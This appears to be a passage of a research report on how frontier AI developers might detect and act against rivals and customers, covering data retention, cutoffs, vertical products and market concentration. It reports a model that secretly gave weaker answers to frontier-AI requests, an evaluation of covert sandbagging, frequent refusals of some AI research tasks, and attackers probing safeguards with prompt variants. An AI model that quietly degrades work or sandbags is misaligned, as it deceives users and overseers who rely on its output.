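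A customer who proved a breach might recover little. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows. A start-up that paid $240,000 in that period and lost a business worth $5 million could recover less than 5% of its loss, though it could also seek an order to stop the misuse. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement has a similar limit, except for wilful misconduct.

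Anthropic's contract bars customers from using its services to build a competing product or service. OpenAI's contract bars customers from using outputs to develop competing AI models, apart from narrow exceptions. Neither contract stops the developer from competing with its customers.

Both developers can also change their terms. Anthropic has to give 30 days' notice and can't apply changes retroactively. OpenAI must give the same notice of changes that materially affect customers, and under the 2025 version of its terms, most changes don't apply to orders both sides have already signed.

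### The dispute over zero data retention

Under a zero data retention agreement, a developer doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Many large companies had such agreements with Anthropic. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under new terms that overrode those agreements.

Anthropic's reason for keeping the data was safety. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Software that checks each request separately and then discards it could miss the pattern. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited cases, such as when the safety software flags one, and a tamper-proof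 log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it.

Customers objected strongly. Forlini (2026), in *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reports that some executives feared their methods would leak to competitors or that the developers would build competing products. In July, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that businesses "pay for intelligence twice", first with money and then with the knowledge they reveal. Alex Karp, head of the data-analysis company Palantir, gave a similar warning. Microsoft and Palantir both sell AI products to businesses and gain if customers distrust the developers.

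In September, The Information reported that several large companies had limited their use of Fable. 李, in *AI数据隐私担忧升温，英伟达、Palantir等限制Anthropic模型使用，微软借机争夺企业客户*, summarizes the report for Chinese readers:

| Company | Reported limit |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Uses Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and its own Nemotron models for tasks such as monitoring its supply chain |
| Palantir | Stopped offering Fable to its customers and demanded a zero-retention promise that Anthropic couldn't revoke |
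| Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy | Barred staff from using Fable on its proprietary cybersecurity software |
| A large American utility | Dropped a test of Fable on core power systems but kept Anthropic's products for finance and personnel work |

These limits show that large companies took the risk seriously. They aren't evidence that Anthropic misused anyone's data.

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention and previewed a system that looks for misuse across related requests. The customer keeps the content, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns only its type and severity.

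Anthropic announced its own version on 1 September. The company says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, and alerts go to their staff. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that by 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

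Thirty-day retention is still the default. While the new system rolls out, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention, but Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this option to their "own internal business applications". A company that sells a product built on Fable needs a separate agreement with Anthropic to offer zero retention to its business customers. Start-ups that build such products are the customers most likely to become challengers and so have the most reason to want zero retention, but they don't get it automatically for those products.

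Zero retention also leaves the developer's billing records intact. The developer can't go back to a start-up's prompts, but it can still see if the start-up's use has grown eightfold in six months. The dispute was about prompts, which are more sensitive than billing records, but early detection might need only the billing records.

### Could a developer learn a customer's trade and replace it?

In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, an article for the law and security site Lawfare, Dinneen and Vagle (2026) describe how a developer could come to compete with its own customers. It would collect information from a customer's prompts, files and outputs, use it to become expert in the customer's business, and then sell a product in the customer's market. Better models would make customers more dependent and give the developer more information to learn from.

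A customer might agree to let a developer train on its information, perhaps in return for payment or a specialized model. A dominant developer might require this as a condition of access. A developer might also do it secretly, by breaking the contract or exploiting gaps in it. At present, the developer would have to store the information until it trained its next model. Dinneen and Vagle expect that models may soon learn directly from conversations, in which case a ban on storing data would no longer prevent such training.

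They think software, law and finance are most exposed, because a company's requests in these fields can reveal the product itself. Combined requests from many employees could reveal more than any one employee knows.

Dinneen and Vagle concede that it is unclear whether any developer does this. They also accept that much of what makes a business work may be tacit knowledge that a developer couldn't reconstruct from prompts, and that competition between developers would make it harder to force customers to share data. The behaviour of Palantir and Nvidia supports the point about competition. According to 李, Palantir stopped offering Fable and then got access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with zero data retention, and Nvidia had its own models.

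Anthropic says it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will", and OpenAI says it doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. These statements don't settle whether the companies learn from data about their customers in other ways. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that both collect metadata, meaning information about how customers use a service. Anthropic describes its usage data as aggregated and anonymized, and OpenAI says it uses metadata only "to better understand how our services are used."

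李 reports a broader use at OpenAI. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company uses some metadata to improve its models, including one it had recently used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. The contract doesn't clearly forbid this if metadata isn't part of a customer's input or output.

The most public accusation also concerned that problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent most of a year on it with AI tools that included OpenAI's Codex, and had a key result by August. OpenAI says rumours of a breakthrough prompted it to put about 10,000 AI agents on the problem. Buckmaster posted the pair's results on 7 September 2026 and said news of their progress had leaked. OpenAI announced its own solution the next day.

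OpenAI first said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped improve its models. Two days later, it said an internal review had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, through training or otherwise. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this. But if OpenAI's account is right, a rumour was enough to direct its effort. A developer with enough computing power may only need to know that a problem is worth working on, much as Google would in L Rudolf L's cloning scenario.

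### Where the law falls short

Dinneen and Vagle find gaps in each area of law that a customer might use:

- **Contract law** depends on customers noticing a breach, but only the developer knows what it trains on. Summaries or statistics that it derives from customer content may also fall outside the definitions of input and output.
- **Trade-secret law** protects specific secrets. A customer can't simply claim that something valuable lies in millions of words of prompts, and a court would struggle to remove a secret from a trained model.
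- **American antitrust law** mainly protects competition between firms. Before a developer enters its customer's market, it isn't a competitor there. After it enters, the market has one more competitor, so the customer has a case only if the developer threatens to monopolize the market.

Their reading of the contracts is somewhat too pessimistic. They recommend listing what a developer may do with customer data instead of what it may not do, but OpenAI's clause already begins with such a list. They also quote the promises on training without considering the confidentiality clauses, which cover more uses. These clauses should also help customers bring trade-secret claims, because sharing a secret without a duty of confidentiality can destroy its legal protection. However, breaches are still hard to notice, whatever the wording.

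European law can punish a dominant company for exploiting its customers, but cases take years. The Digital Markets Act's ban on using business customers' data, which followed the Amazon case, doesn't help much because the Commission left AI services off the list of services the act regulates.

Dinneen and Vagle suggest letting companies share the data terms they have negotiated, so that smaller customers know what to ask for. They also propose audits of training data, fixed damages and a duty like the one on American telephone companies, which need customers' consent before using what they learn from carrying their calls to market their own services. They warn that strict rules adopted before the problem appears could stifle innovation.

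### What cloud companies see of the developers

AI developers are also customers, because they rent computing from cloud companies that may compete with them. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that might be unavailable to others. The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud services. The report described risks to competition but didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

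Google is an established developer of frontier models, so its partnership with Anthropic gave it private information about a direct rival. That access is much better documented than any use of the information against Anthropic. A cloud company that owns part of a developer also gains when the developer succeeds, so it has less reason to use such information to hold the developer back.

Cloud companies also sell the developers' models. A business that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service pays Amazon, so Amazon can see how quickly Claude's sales there are growing. Anthropic says data retained from Bedrock stays in Amazon's cloud. For some models, Amazon requires customers to let it share data with the model's developer.

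### Detecting rivals that copy a model

A company that trains its own models doesn't need to use a competitor's API, so AI developers see less of each other's work than of other companies' work. The main exception is distillation, in which a company trains a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not stand out in a single customer's records. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through network addresses, details of the requests and help from other companies.

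Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could see which abilities a rival was trying to build. It also saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. This is the clearest published example of a frontier developer using its own traffic to learn about a rival's unreleased product.

These are Anthropic's figures and attributions, and outsiders can't see the account records behind them. All three companies were already well known, and DeepSeek had been famous around the world for a year. Anthropic learned what they were doing earlier than it otherwise would have, but it didn't discover any new rivals.

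Developers need records of requests to catch this kind of copying, and the same records could show them what their customers are building. If a customer keeps its own logs instead, the developer is less likely to learn what the customer is building, but it also has less evidence if the customer is copying the model.

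## How have frontier AI developers acted against possible rivals?

Since mid-2025, frontier AI developers have cut off customers, entered their markets, hired away their leaders and held back some abilities of the developers' own best models. I know of no case in which a developer used AI to find a rival that others had overlooked. Nearly all the targets were already among the best-known companies in their fields.

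### Cutting customers off

Windsurf made an AI coding assistant that ran partly on Claude, and by April 2025 it had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. In June, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the company for $3 billion, Anthropic ended nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3.x models. Windsurf, which Cognition later bought, said in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) that it had received less than a week's notice and had always been willing to pay. It withdrew these models from free users who didn't have their own API key, and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount.

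The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports two reasons that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan gave for the cut. He said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing power. The shortage explains why Anthropic might want to drop a customer, but not why it chose Windsurf. According to The American Bazaar, the rival coding tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have direct access to Claude 4 on the day it launched, while Windsurf did not.

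Windsurf also competed with Claude Code, the coding tool Anthropic had launched that February, but so did Cursor, which kept its access to Claude. By 16 July OpenAI's bid for Windsurf had failed, Cognition (the maker of Devin) had taken the company over, and all paying Windsurf users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4 for the first time. This fits Kaplan's account that Anthropic cut Windsurf's access because OpenAI, already a known rival, might buy it.

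OpenAI later did much the same to Cursor. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, said in April 2026 that it had the right to buy Cursor or pay $10 billion to work with it (Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026)). SpaceX completed the purchase in August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, with 12 November as the proposed last day, and would not give it the forthcoming model Astra.

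OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* attributes the decision to broken contracts. OpenAI says that Twitter broke its terms after Musk bought the company, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated them too. OpenAI also had competitive reasons, since its models compete with xAI's Grok and its coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. But OpenAI had supplied Cursor for nearly four years, so competition between the coding tools is unlikely to have been the trigger.

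OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel if Cursor changed owners. A clause like this can protect a developer even if it doesn't detect rivals early. A competitor of OpenAI must expect a start-up it buys to lose access to OpenAI's models, so it should offer less for the start-up. The start-up's investors, who usually count on a sale, then have a weaker set of buyers. The effect can't have been large for Cursor, which sold for $60 billion.

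Customers have little legal protection if an AI developer drops them. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Europe's rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them.

In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, according to *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a post that credits ChatGPT-6 as its writer. Anthropic said that OpenAI had used Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, and that this broke the ban on building competing products. OpenAI said that Anthropic could still use its API.

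Under that ban, a start-up that compares several models, or builds something close to its supplier's own product, has to guess whether the supplier will consider this a breach. OpenAI can do without Claude, but a company that sells a product built on Claude may lose its business if it guesses wrong.

A developer can also cut rivals off from users. Meta changed the terms for WhatsApp's business interface, which other companies' AI assistants used to reach people. The European Commission ordered Meta to restore their access while it investigates. This resembles Facebook's decision to cut off Vine, except that the Commission intervened before its case was over.

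### Competing with customers

By June 2026, Anthropic had introduced 13 tools for particular industries or kinds of work, starting with Claude Code, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders*, which cites The Information. In May 2026 the company added agents for financial services, Claude for Legal and Claude for Small Business. Each new tool puts Anthropic in competition with companies that pay for its models.

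The angriest dispute is over Claude Design, an Anthropic product released in April 2026 that turns written descriptions into visual designs. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* summarizes The Information's report, *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*. Weeks before the launch, Anthropic asked the design-software companies Figma and Canva to join as partners. Just before the release, it added so many features that the product competed with theirs. Figma withdrew, and its chief executive, Dylan Field, said Anthropic was "not consistently candid in their communications."

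Anthropic's *Claude Design* describes the product more mildly, as a way to make a first version that users can refine, share or hand off to the tools they already use. Both accounts can be true, because a product that starts out feeding work into Figma can also give some people a reason not to use Figma.

Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, sat on Figma's board until the week of the launch. eWeek's *Anthropic Drops ‘Figma-Killer’ as Canva Goes All-In on AI* reports that he resigned on the day Canva presented its own new AI product. Lemley and Wansley warned that incumbents could use board seats to learn a rival's plans. There is no evidence that Krieger passed anything on, and Anthropic didn't need inside information to know that many people pay for design software.

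Developers also send engineers to work inside large companies and help them use the models. Semafor reported in July 2026 that some customers see this as reconnaissance, because the engineers return with detailed knowledge of how banks, retailers and consultancies work. If developers do learn their customers' businesses this way, they learn through people rather than through AI.

So far, AI developers that entered their customers' markets have hurt those customers less than the customers feared. The Decoder reports that Claude Code overtook both Cursor and GitHub Copilot in revenue, yet SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, was valued at $11 billion in March 2026. In August, three months after Claude for Legal came out, Harvey was in talks to raise money at a $15.5 billion valuation, with annualized revenue above $350 million (Stepmark's *August 14th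 Newsletter* (2026), citing The Information). Three months is a short time to judge by, and investors may be valuing the growth of the whole market.

The writing tool Jasper is the usual example of a start-up that fared worse. It raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could do much of the same work for free. *Incumbents Kill Startups. Sometimes*, an essay from studioalpha, uses Jasper to illustrate a product that was too much like a single feature, and argues that start-ups last longer when they handle a whole process, including permissions, records and responsibility for mistakes. The essay relies on chosen examples, but its argument fits Harvey. It also implies that OpenAI hurt Jasper without aiming at it, since ChatGPT was a general product.

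### Buying the people

After OpenAI's bid for Windsurf failed, Google hired Windsurf's leaders and paid a large fee to license its technology. Cognition bought what was left. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* compares the Google deal with Google's earlier deal with Character.AI, Microsoft's with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept and Meta's with Scale AI. Such deals let an AI company quickly hire a start-up's key people and use its technology, with less risk that regulators will delay or block the deal than in an ordinary acquisition.

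Section 5 noted that when a company buys an AI start-up and closes it, the engineers may rebuild the product elsewhere. Hiring the engineers also prevents this, and may leave the start-up too weak to compete. But the start-up keeps its product and customers, and in Windsurf's case another company bought both and continued the business.

Competition authorities have begun to treat hire-and-license deals as mergers. In September 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger, but cleared it. The European Commission dropped its review that month because the countries that had referred the deal withdrew their requests after the Illumina judgment. Such deals can therefore still escape review in places where the start-up is small.

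None of these purchases looks like the cheap early deals described in section 2. OpenAI was ready to pay $3 billion for Windsurf, and SpaceX paid twenty times that for Cursor. SpaceX also did not buy Cursor to shut it down. Cursor (2026) says the sale gives it the computing power to train stronger models, and the two companies had already released Grok 4.5 together in July.

### Keeping the best models back

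On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first model in its most powerful class to go on general sale. Anthropic disclosed in the accompanying document that the model would, without telling users, give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms."

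Researchers objected to Anthropic's covert limits on Claude Fable 5 within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes critics, including some usually sympathetic to Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for "monopolistic behavior by labs". Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible. It now openly sends flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and gives API developers a reason (Fortune, 2026).

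Making the limits visible doesn't answer an objection from Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai. He argued that if the aim is to slow dangerous progress, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Anthropic did the reverse, so the frontier still advances and the gap between Anthropic and the others grows. Anthropic could reply that it trusts its own precautions more than an unknown customer's. That may be sincere, but a company protecting its lead would say the same thing.

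Since then Anthropic has limited the models themselves. According to Hetzscholdt's post, Anthropic said when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 that it had deliberately held back improvements in the skills that would most directly speed up frontier AI development, such as improving the design of language models. In those areas the two models perform at about the level of the earlier Opus 5.5. A limit put in during training would also slow Anthropic's own researchers, but only if they use the released models.

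The independent evaluator METR checked whether a model secretly does bad work for possible rivals. The model often refused a handful of AI research tasks, but METR found no meaningful sign that it deliberately underperformed. METR accepts that its methods could miss a sophisticated attempt.

Other limits have a clearer safety reason but still affect competition. Anthropic says on its help pages that it doesn't recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional drug development, because the safeguards block a large fraction of biology requests that could also help someone make a weapon. In *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a summary of an August 2026 report in The Information, 龙 writes that Anthropic has itself moved into AI drug discovery and that developers don't have to weaken the models that run their own products. If Anthropic's drug researchers use the model without these safeguards, a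 start-up in the same field that relies on Fable is at a disadvantage.

Computer security is similar. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses Mythos 5 in its own service for scanning companies' code but declines to release the model for general use. A start-up that sells a competing scanner can't simply buy access to the same model.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted in April 2026 that soon only the companies that create the most powerful models would have access to them, and everyone else would get smaller versions. Casado sits on Cursor's board, so he had a stake in this. Developers also have strong reasons to keep selling access. API access brings in billions of dollars, and 龙 expects that Anthropic would face a large antitrust investigation if it withheld its models to hold back competitors.

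Some of the limits come from governments. The Trump administration has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to release some new models in stages, with the companies approving customers one at a time. The Information reported that on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic suspended customers' access to its latest models because of a government order. A customer that loses access to a model may therefore not know whether the decision came from its supplier, the supplier's safety team or the government.

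### Did anyone find these rivals early?

The developers did not need to search for any of the companies they acted against.

| Company | Action | What was already public | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | Anthropic cut it off, June 2025 | A reported $3 billion sale to OpenAI | Google hired its leaders and Cognition bought the rest |
| OpenAI | Anthropic cut it off, August 2025 | ChatGPT | Still a frontier developer |
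| Figma | Anthropic launched Claude Design, April 2026 | A stock-market listing | Still competing |
| Canva | Anthropic launched Claude Design, April 2026 | 265 million users | Launched its own image model |
| Harvey | Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, May 2026 | An $11 billion valuation | In talks at $15.5 billion |
| Cursor | OpenAI announced a cutoff, August 2026 | A $60 billion sale | Part of SpaceX |

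The nearest thing to AI-led detection is the software that screens requests to Fable. It identifies customers who seem to be working on frontier models and immediately gives them a weaker model. The software combines detection and preemption at a scale no team of people could manage. But it screens for types of work rather than particular companies, and it can't distinguish a future rival from a university group.

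It also has the base-rate problem from section 3. A rate of 0.03% means 30 flags in every 100,000 requests. If one request in 100,000 comes from a company with a real chance of building a frontier model, and the software catches every one, 29 of the 30 flags are on other requests. These false flags do Anthropic little harm, because a flag leads only to a weaker answer. A developer that spent money on each flag, by buying or copying the company, would need far better precision.

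The known cases are biased towards famous companies. Journalists write about Cursor and Canva, but a founder with four employees might never learn why a developer copied their product. Journalists reported on Facebook's use of Onavo in 2017, nearly four years after Facebook bought the company, and Facebook's internal emails came out even later. No comparable documents have come out about how AI developers choose which products to build. The cases are good evidence of how developers treat rivals they know about, but weak evidence of whether they also watch for unknown ones.

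### How customers have responded

The cheapest protection is to use several suppliers. The coding company Factory sells a router that sends each request to the most cost-effective model, and its chief executive told Axios that many tasks don't need Anthropic's Opus. Axios' *CEOs go bargain hunting for AI* (2026) describes this mainly as a way to save money, but a company that already switches between models can also survive losing one.

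An invented example shows why this discourages cutoffs. Suppose a coding start-up earns $200 million a year from its users and pays an AI developer $100 million for the use of the developer's model, of which $40 million is profit. If the developer cuts the start-up off, some users will move to the developer's own coding tool, where it keeps 60% of what they pay as profit. It has to win a third of the start-up's revenue to make up for the lost $40 million. If the start-up can switch to an equally good model on the same day, few users will leave and the developer will lose money.

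The result changes when computing power is scarce, because the developer can then sell the capacity to someone else and lose nothing. Any user it wins is therefore a gain. This is why Kaplan's remark about a shortage matters, though it doesn't explain the choice of Windsurf.

Open-weight models give stronger protection, because nobody can withdraw a model that a company runs on its own machines. They also let a company keep its requests and growth hidden from competitors. But they aren't a full replacement for customers who need the best model.

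Some customers train their own models. 龙 reports that Harvey and Cursor have started doing so to depend less on Anthropic and OpenAI. Windsurf built a family of models for software engineering, partly to cut costs. Sacra's *Windsurf builds SWE model family* notes that running outside models could cost Windsurf more than it charged its users.

Canva followed in October 2026 with Craft, an image model trained on templates that people had designed (Hale, 2026, *Canva launches Craft*). Until then it had relied on outside suppliers for such features, according to *Canva launches Craft, its first in-house image model* (gen-ai.news, 2026). Craft gives Canva control over its image generation, but it doesn't replace the language models that turn a user's description into a finished presentation, which is where Claude Design competes.

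Training a model good enough to replace Claude or GPT takes far more computing power than most start-ups can pay for. Cursor partnered with SpaceX to speed up its training, and the partnership ended in Cursor's sale four months later. Cursor no longer depends on OpenAI, but it now belongs to another frontier developer. Harvey, which is still independent, will be a better test of whether a customer can end this dependence by training its own models.

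## Would earlier detection concentrate power among frontier AI developers?

Whether better detection would leave fewer companies in control of the most capable AI depends on which rivals it finds. Those rivals may be other frontier developers or some of the thousands of firms that use the developers' models.

### Rivals at the frontier are hard to miss

As discussed in section 1, a would-be frontier developer is hard to overlook because of the resources it needs. Its hiring can also reveal it to competitors. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for large AI models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) note that newcomers often have to hire staff from the market leaders and pay them extra to move. A leader may therefore learn about a serious newcomer when its own researchers resign.

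For example, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in March 2023. Seventeen months later, its Grok-2 model was among the top three on a leaderboard where users compare models' answers. OpenAI can hardly have overlooked a company started by its own co-founder. In October 2024, it insisted that its new investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, agree not to invest in its rivals. A blanket condition like this doesn't require OpenAI to detect any particular rival, but it didn't stop xAI from raising $20 billion in early 2026.

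The free-rider problem from section 2 also gets worse as the number of incumbents grows. In the textbook model, four firms would earn 16 each and five would earn 11 each. Keeping the fifth out is worth 5 to each of the four, but the newcomer won't sell for less than 11. A developer buying it alone would profit only if it knew that the newcomer's chance of success was more than twice what investors believed. That is unlikely when the newcomer is raising billions from well-informed funds.

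### What people knew about DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is a good test of this argument because its success surprised many people. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through problems step by step and rivalled OpenAI's best on many benchmarks. On 27 January, Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any listed company, according to Caixin Global's *How DeepSeek Is Redefining the Future of AI* (2025).

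Specialists had long known about DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* reports that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, bought 10,000 Nvidia chips in 2021. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reported to Chinese readers that High-Flyer was one of at most five companies in China with more than 10,000 such chips, and that it wanted to develop artificial general intelligence.

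DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024. The next day, Patel and Nishball (2024) wrote in *OpenAI Is Doomed?* that the model had been trained with a twentieth of GPT-4's computation, was much cheaper than any comparable model, and had an original design. They concluded that Chinese companies were "now competitive". A week later, Clark (2024) praised DeepSeek's team in *Import AI 372* for its deep understanding of how to train ambitious models. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so at least one frontier developer was paying attention to DeepSeek eight months before the stock market fell.

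In November 2024, ChinaTalk published a translated interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and called the company "The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race". A month later DeepSeek released V3, the model on which it built R1. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and that people should have taken notice at the time, adding "we certainly did".

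OpenAI also had a private warning. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) reports that in autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft told OpenAI, and both companies blocked the suspicious accounts, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek still released R1 a few months later.

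DeepSeek's competitors would therefore have learned little from software that read technical papers. Such software might have helped investors, although many of them may have misjudged DeepSeek's importance even after they knew about it. Amodei found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling", because he expected companies to spend any savings on training better models. The shares rose almost 9% the next day.

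### What rivals could have done about it

DeepSeek's rivals had few good options, no matter how early they detected it. Liang said in the interview that he had no plans to raise money in the short term, so rivals had no outside investors to scare off. An American developer could not realistically have bought the company either, since the American and Chinese governments would probably both have objected.

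DeepSeek was easy to copy because it published its methods, but copying didn't eliminate it. Within five days of V2's release, the Chinese company Zhipu cut the price of one of its models, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent soon cut their prices too. Despite these quick responses by much larger companies, DeepSeek went on to release V3 and R1.

Cutting off DeepSeek's chip supply was the most promising approach, but only governments could do that. Even an alert government would have struggled to spot a future rival in 2021, when the buyer was a hedge fund that used AI for trading. Warnings about every trading firm that placed a large chip order would nearly all have been wrong. Amodei prefers to restrict exports to China as a whole, so officials don't have to guess which company will succeed. His advice warrants some caution because he runs a competitor of DeepSeek, though he says the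 aim is to prevent military dominance and not to target DeepSeek.

### The markets that use AI

Frontier developers have more to learn about the firms that use their models, because these firms are numerous and often obscure. Billing records give each developer private information about its customers. Free-riding also matters less here. If Anthropic replaces a legal start-up, it wins many of the start-up's customers, while OpenAI and Google gain little.

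Developers can also enter many markets cheaply. Korinek and Vipra point out that one model can edit text, check code and plan holidays, so a developer can spread the cost of training across all these uses. A developer can also influence a market without entering it. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. A developer with good data on its customers could give such access to firms that were unlikely to compete with it.

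Success in the legal software market doesn't by itself protect a developer from other frontier developers, just as copying a car-boot organizer didn't protect Amazon from other marketplaces. It could help indirectly, by paying for training. Independent applications are also an important way for less famous developers to reach users. A coding tool that sends each request to whichever model is best can move thousands of customers to a newcomer's model in a day. If a developer replaces that tool with its own, the newcomer has to win those customers one at a time.

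This is the most plausible way early detection could strengthen a frontier developer, but it would have to happen in many markets to have much effect.

### Stronger forces than detection

#### The cost of training

Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and they cite an estimate of $130 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. At that rate, a model trained in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion. Konwinski similarly puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*.

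Suppose developers together earn 60 before paying for training, and a competitive model costs 10. The market can then support six developers. If the cost triples to 30 while earnings only double to 120, the market can support only four. Korinek and Vipra don't know whether costs or earnings will grow faster. They think rising costs were an important reason Inflection, Adept and Character.ai made deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2024. If so, rising costs helped remove three challengers.

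Earlier detection could help a leader notice a more efficient way to train models. Amodei says developers often find improvements that make training about 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes twice, and occasionally ten times. Suppose a leader has three times as many chips as a challenger, roughly the largest gap Amodei guessed between the major American companies and DeepSeek in early 2025. The challenger would still be behind after doubling its efficiency, but a tenfold improvement would give it more than three times the leader's effective computing power until the leader adopted the same method.

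A leader that learned of the method after one month instead of six would shorten that dangerous period by five months. AI could help by reading every new paper and testing the most promising ideas, and the leader wouldn't have to buy another company. Customers would also benefit from the better models, so this kind of detection could preserve a lead without harming them. But Korinek and Vipra note that most developers have published less about their methods since ChatGPT came out. A leader may hear about an unpublished method only when someone who knows it changes jobs.

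#### Chips and cloud computing

A few companies control the hardware that every developer needs. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, reports that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

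Most challengers come to cloud companies for computing capacity, so these companies don't need to search for them. Detection could help a cloud company decide which small customer to worry about, for example by noticing that one customer's training runs were growing unusually fast. It could then raise that customer's price or give priority to its own models. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and also building its own models, could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI is still a leading developer, so having this power doesn't guarantee that a company will use it or that using it will work.

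#### Models that developers keep for themselves

Section 3 argued that detection software gives incumbents no discount if investors have the same software. A developer might get a discount, however, if its best model isn't for sale. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an article from a career-advice organization, notes that companies already use some models without releasing them. If such a model could predict which start-ups will succeed much better than any model on the market, its owner would have a signal that investors couldn't buy.

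The start-up tests in section 3 suggest that this advantage would be small unless the developer also used private data, such as its billing records.

#### A lead that grows by itself

The strongest force toward concentration could be what Korinek and Vipra call the intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better models uses them in its own research, so it builds the next model faster than its competitors.

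Suppose a leader is six months ahead, and AI makes its research 50% faster but a follower's only 20% faster. After a year, the leader has made 18 months of progress at the old pace and the follower 14.4, so the gap has grown to 9.6 months. Korinek and Vipra say the leader can keep pulling away as long as further progress doesn't get harder too quickly. 80,000 Hours thinks the effect could also be weak or short-lived, in which case slower developers could catch up.

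Detection would matter most near the start of this process. While the gap is small, a follower with a better method could still overtake the leader, so the leader has good reason to look for that method. Once the leader is several years ahead, it is safe from almost everyone whether or not it watches them.

### From market power to power in general

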